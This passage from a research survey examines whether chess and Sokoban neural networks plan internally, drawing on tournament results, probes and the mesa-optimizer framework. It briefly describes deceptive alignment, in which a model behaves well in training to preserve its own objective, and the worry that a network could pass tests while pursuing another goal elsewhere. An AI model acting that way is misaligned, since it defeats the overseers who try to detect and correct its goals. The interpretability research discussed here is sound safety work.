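The network has learned how the pieces move in general, since most of its moves are legal even on the strangest boards. But it can make legal moves without planning, so the quality of its moves matters more as evidence of planning.

The network finds the complete solution in 54.7% of the unusual puzzles, only slightly below its 58.8% on the ordinary ones. Either look-ahead or learned patterns could explain this result, because an extra queen doesn't necessarily change the pattern that makes a tactic work. A mating attack, for example, can look much the same with or without another queen in a far corner.

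In all four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles, the network moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is because it shields its own king. In one case, Black's queen would give checkmate on g2, but leaving d5 exposes Black's king to White's queen. The network seems to have recognised the mate but missed the immediate consequence of the move. We would expect such errors if the network relied on shallow patterns instead of planning, but it made only four in 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

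The low agreement with Stockfish on the other boards is harder to interpret because they may have many winning moves. Each puzzle usually has one clearly best move, but a player with an extra queen may have several ways to win besides Stockfish's top choice. The problem is worst on the artificial boards, where White has two to four rooks and three to 15 knights against a lone king. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network could not adapt to these boards, but its moves may still have won when they differed from Stockfish's. Playing the positions out would better test whether the network adapted.

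The top-ten score for the starting positions is misleadingly high. At most 20 moves are legal there, and neither Stockfish nor the network ever moves a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12. A random choice among those would be in the top ten about 83% of the time, close to the network's 88.8%. The network's 22.7% agreement with Stockfish's first choice is more meaningful, since a random choice would agree only about 8% of the time.

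### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 is a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Both players get the same arrangement, and the rules are otherwise almost unchanged. Memorised openings are of little use, so a player who relies on them should be weakened much more than one who calculates.

Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, where each pair of players played 100 games. To vary the Chess960 games, a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides.

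| Player | Rating in standard chess | Rating in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| The transformer | 88 | −110 |

The network drops from third place to fifth. Its ratings in the two tournaments are not directly comparable because the average in each is set to zero, so the gaps between its rating and its opponents' are more useful. Measured against the same five Stockfish levels, it loses between 224 and 253 points. A loss of about 240 points means scoring roughly 20% instead of 50% against an opponent it would match in standard chess.

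On Lichess, the same network appears to play Chess960 as well as standard chess, with ratings of 1571 and 1550 respectively. But Lichess rates players against others who play the same variant. The team suggests that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so they may get weaker in Chess960 along with the network. Stockfish searches for its moves in the same way in both games, so it is a more consistent opponent for comparing the two.

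The network most likely plays worse in Chess960 because it relies on shallow patterns, such as familiar arrangements of pieces, well into the game. The rules are almost the same, and nothing suggests that Chess960 requires longer plans. A lack of memorized openings alone would not explain the drop, because the network took over only after Stockfish had played the opening. But the network keeps much of its strength and still outplays the weakest Stockfish level, so some of what it learned carries over.

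The results are worse in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. White still has to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network finished last against five weak levels of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.

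Here the network lacks the concept of Black's new goal, which it has no direct way to learn because its input text describes the board but not the rules. It can still win as Black because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too. A network with an excellent general search would have the same problem if it were searching for a checkmate that cannot happen.

### Looking inside a chess network on Chess960 boards

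In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect six strategic concepts in the internal activations of the original transformer by Ruoss and colleagues. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares from which the opponent cannot easily drive a knight away. They drew the training positions from a collection of 1,500 standard chess positions, then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, labelled by strong players.

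Every probe became less accurate on Chess960. The drops ranged from about 1.5 percentage points for control of the centre to 11.7 for knight outposts. The paper's abstract reports drops of 10–20%, but most of the drops in its results are smaller.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts. The evidence for this is weak, because the probes may be what relies on the patterns. If knight outposts usually come with a certain pawn formation in standard games, a probe could learn to detect the formation and then fail on Chess960 boards, even if the network represents outposts the same way in both games. New probes trained only on Chess960 positions did no better overall, but they had very few training examples.

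The paper also says that the network's rating falls from 2750 in standard chess to near amateur level in Chess960. It cites Ruoss and colleagues for this and includes no games of its own. The tournament by Mészáros and colleagues provides a direct measurement, but for a different and much weaker network.

Neither Chess960 study tests whether a future move influences the present one, so their results could reflect either a loss of look-ahead or poorer judgement of unfamiliar positions. The closest evidence for Leela comes from Cruz's composed boards with two mates, described earlier. L12H12 still attended to the mating squares when Leela played neither mate, so the mechanism carried over better than the choice of move, at least on those boards.

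## Whether these networks are optimizers, and on which boards

Whether a network searches matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some worry that a network might learn to search for ways to achieve a goal of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

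Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the optimizing. Training optimizes an image classifier to label pictures correctly, but the classifier does not usually optimize anything itself.

Training is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that score well on a reward or loss. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The reward or loss is the base objective, and the standard the network uses to choose is the mesa-objective.

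### Why a learned objective raised concern

Developers choose the base objective, but they do not choose the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested searches:

θ* = the parameters θ that maximize E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the policy π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here O_base is the base objective, O_mesa is the mesa-objective, E is an average over situations, and π_θ is the behaviour of a network with parameters θ. The first line contains the network's behaviour but not its mesa-objective, so training cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

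Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the door in each maze, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. If it learned to look for red things, it would skilfully find its way to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective the inner alignment problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the same problem can arise with any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. It also describes the most worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will leave its own objective unchanged.

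In 2019, the idea that a trained network could itself be an optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", was still theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one, because "optimizer" had no precise general definition and researchers could see little of what happens inside networks.

### The argument that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer

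Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer because it represents several options and selects among them using an internal value that differs from the training reward. They distinguish it from transformers that, according to earlier work, fit a linear regression internally, because those transformers do not act as agents.

The options are the routes in the path channels, which can include two routes for the same box. The definition allows a search over plans, so routes qualify. But a route for one box is only part of a solution, so this evidence supports, at most, calling the DRC an optimizer of box routes.

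The DRC selects a route by letting the strongest one suppress the others. An image classifier similarly scores every label and outputs the highest-scoring one, which Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count as optimization. The case for search is much stronger for the DRC because it builds its routes for each board and drops those that run into walls, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed in advance.

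The third premise is the most disputable. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the path channels to a Q function, which estimates how much reward an action will bring in a given state. Every step reduces the reward, but the activity contains no term for path length. They call this difference from the training reward benign.

A network whose objective exactly matches its training reward can still be a mesa-optimizer. A mismatch is evidence that the network has its own objective, but the DRC could also be pursuing the reward imperfectly and choosing a longer route by mistake. In the experiment where the DRC chose the longer route, the team had written two half-finished routes into its memory, which would not normally happen in play. Ordinary boards would provide a better test. The filters that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so the DRC might choose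 a long straight route over a shorter winding one. If it kept choosing such routes even with plenty of thinking time, the case for a different objective would be stronger.

It is also unclear whether activation strength is an objective at all. The same activity marks a route, ranks it and helps it grow, and any rule of thumb can influence the choice of route by raising or lowering that activity. The DRC's usual preference for short routes is a by-product of this growth. Similarly, water poured into a maze reaches the exit first by the shortest route, though nothing in the water represents length. By the bottle-cap standard, "prefer short routes" is not an objective that the DRC represents.

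"Connect each box to a target" is a better candidate. The DRC has channels that mark targets, and its routes change when the targets are elsewhere. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* likewise calls the earlier maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The DRC's range also seems narrow. Researchers could test whether it has an objective that can be redirected by changing its internal signals to mark an empty square as a target, then checking whether it pushes a box there.

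The quantity that selects the DRC's plan does not track reward, but the network also has a value head that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably does this by counting active squares in the path channels, which would take the route's length into account. Training uses this estimate to improve the network, but the network does not use it to choose a route.

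The DRC is a mesa-optimizer if activation strength counts as an explicitly represented objective, and a borderline case if it does not. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues cited mesa-optimizers as a reason to study the network, but they tentatively concluded that it did not search, which would have meant it was not a mesa-optimizer. In a later conference talk, they called it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

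### Whether Leela has an objective

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that an ordinary reinforcement learning network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Leela plays well in a single pass, but it learned by imitating a search, so it only partly tests this prediction. Researchers have found look-ahead in Leela and, in Cruz's puzzles with two good lines, some signs that it uses more than one line, but they have not found a tree search.

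Other arguments in the 2019 paper also imply that Leela is less likely than the DRC to be a mesa-optimizer. The DRC has a memory that carries over intermediate results, which should make learned optimization easier. Leela has to finish within 15 layers, and such a tight limit on computing time should favour rules of thumb worked out during training.

Leela's objective is harder to find than its look-ahead. In a blog post with colleagues, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play, but expects any such search to be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb. Leela might not represent the objective of winning anywhere. Jenner also thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have a "goal slot", a part of the network where a different goal could be inserted to redirect the search, though the team did not look for one.

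The value head is the obvious candidate because it explicitly estimates the chance of winning and guides the search in the full engine, an optimizer that people designed. But when Leela runs without the engine's search, the value head evaluates only the current position, and the policy head does not receive the result. In nearly all forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a move that its own value head would rate below the correct one.

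The value head could still reflect an objective elsewhere in the network. Leela's shared layers might estimate how well each line ends, and the policy and value heads might both use those estimates. Jenner's informal test with two mating attacks fits this idea, because the evaluation stayed high until the team disrupted both attacks. But the test measured Leela's evaluation of the position, not its choice of move. A stronger test would find the estimate for the end of one line, raise it, and check whether that line's first move becomes more likely. Without such a result, the evidence shows that Leela looks ahead but not that it is an optimizer.

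### Can a network be an optimizer on some boards only?

For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. On this view, a network that contains a search is an optimizer on every board, just as a chess program is still a search program when it has only one legal move. This view fits the DRC fairly well, because the DRC applies the same filters to every square of every board. It also implies that the network should keep trying to connect boxes to targets on unfamiliar boards, which the network did even on levels with no agent. It does not imply that the network will succeed, and on large levels the network's routes fade.

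Calling Leela as a whole an optimizer would lead us to expect look-ahead to influence its moves more often than it does. Look-ahead strongly affects Leela's choice in many sacrifices but has little measurable effect in some other lines. Jenner may be right that the mechanism is always running to some extent, but if it often has no influence on the move, knowing that it is there does little to help us predict what Leela will play.

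Another answer is that optimization is a property of the computation on a given input. Many chess engines play the opening from a stored list of moves and search only when the list runs out, so the same program optimizes on some moves and not on others. The DRC might likewise optimize when a box could take either of two routes, but not when only one route is possible.

This answer describes the networks more accurately but makes their behaviour on new inputs harder to predict. Good behaviour in tests would provide little reassurance if the network used only rules of thumb on the test boards and searched for ways to achieve its own objective elsewhere. Researchers would have to know what triggers the search, or check each board separately. In the DRC, they can look for competing routes in the path channels. The nearest equivalent for Leela, patching the square of a future move, works only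 if researchers already know which move to look for, so it would help little on an unfamiliar board.

The third answer is that optimization is a matter of degree. Hubinger and colleagues sketch a way to measure it in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Selecting one of two routes takes one bit, and selecting one of eight takes three. In their simplified model, training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It spends f(x) of them on giving the network the ability to contribute x bits through its own search, and divides the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is then

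(P − f(x)) / N + x

If each further bit of search ability takes more bits of training than the last, and training has enough bits available, the total is highest where f′(x) = N, the point at which one more bit of the network's own search ability would take N bits of training. The more varied the situations, the more search the network should learn to do. Sokoban levels vary a lot but share the same local rules, so the model probably overestimates the pressure to search in this case.

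By this measure, the DRC contributes one bit when it chooses between two equally plausible routes. Four boxes can go to four targets in 24 ways, so choosing the best arrangement could take up to 4.6 bits, but there is no evidence that the DRC compares all 24. Most of its skill may come from what training built into its filters. For Leela, treating optimization as a matter of degree also fits Jenner's view that there is a continuous range from simple patterns to general search.

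If optimization is a matter of degree, then the more a network's choice depends on its own search, the more its objective should matter on new boards. When the choice depends mainly on learned preferences, the board's similarity to the training boards should matter more. This view of optimization seems the most realistic for both networks, but it is also the hardest to use. Measuring optimization in bits does not identify the objective. The amount of search can also vary from board to board, so researchers would need to measure it on many kinds of board.

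### How useful the results are for AI safety

Jenner considers the chess results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He roughly estimates that about 10% of his motivation for the project was to find a simple example of learned search, another 10% was to find out whether such search arises naturally, and about 35% was to gain experience studying complex algorithms inside networks without working out every detail. Much of the rest was that the project seemed enjoyable and would build his skills.

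His verdict is modest mainly because the usual safety concerns apply to a general search with a compact objective, which he never expected to find in Leela. He also doubts that a vague understanding of a network's algorithm would be directly useful. Probes might be an easier way to find the parts of a network that matter for safety.

One reader replied that Jenner might be underrating the work. If similar methods worked on future systems that plan in the real world, researchers could use them to find the future actions that explain an AI's current ones, and so learn whether it was planning a coup. This would not require an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post had suggested, but he saw several obstacles. Chess has a simple and fully known set of states and actions, and strong engines can supply the correct reason for a move. Researchers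 studying a more general system might have no examples where they know for certain why it acted. He also thought the team's results could not show whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning. He was reasonably optimistic that much more work could settle this for Leela.

Filan suggested in their interview that working out what "search" and "look-ahead" mean could be valuable, since different algorithms might raise different safety concerns. Jenner agreed, but said his team chose its definition mainly because it matched what they could show, rather than starting from a particular danger. He suspected that planning inside a language model would look quite different, and thought studying it would be much harder but probably more relevant.

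Taufeeque and colleagues are more hopeful about the DRC. They want a reliable way to tell whether a network is an optimizer and what its goal is, so that developers can detect and correct a goal that differs from the intended one. A small network with a harmless mismatch is a convenient place to start. However, the dispute over activation strength shows that even a well-understood mechanism can leave its objective unclear.
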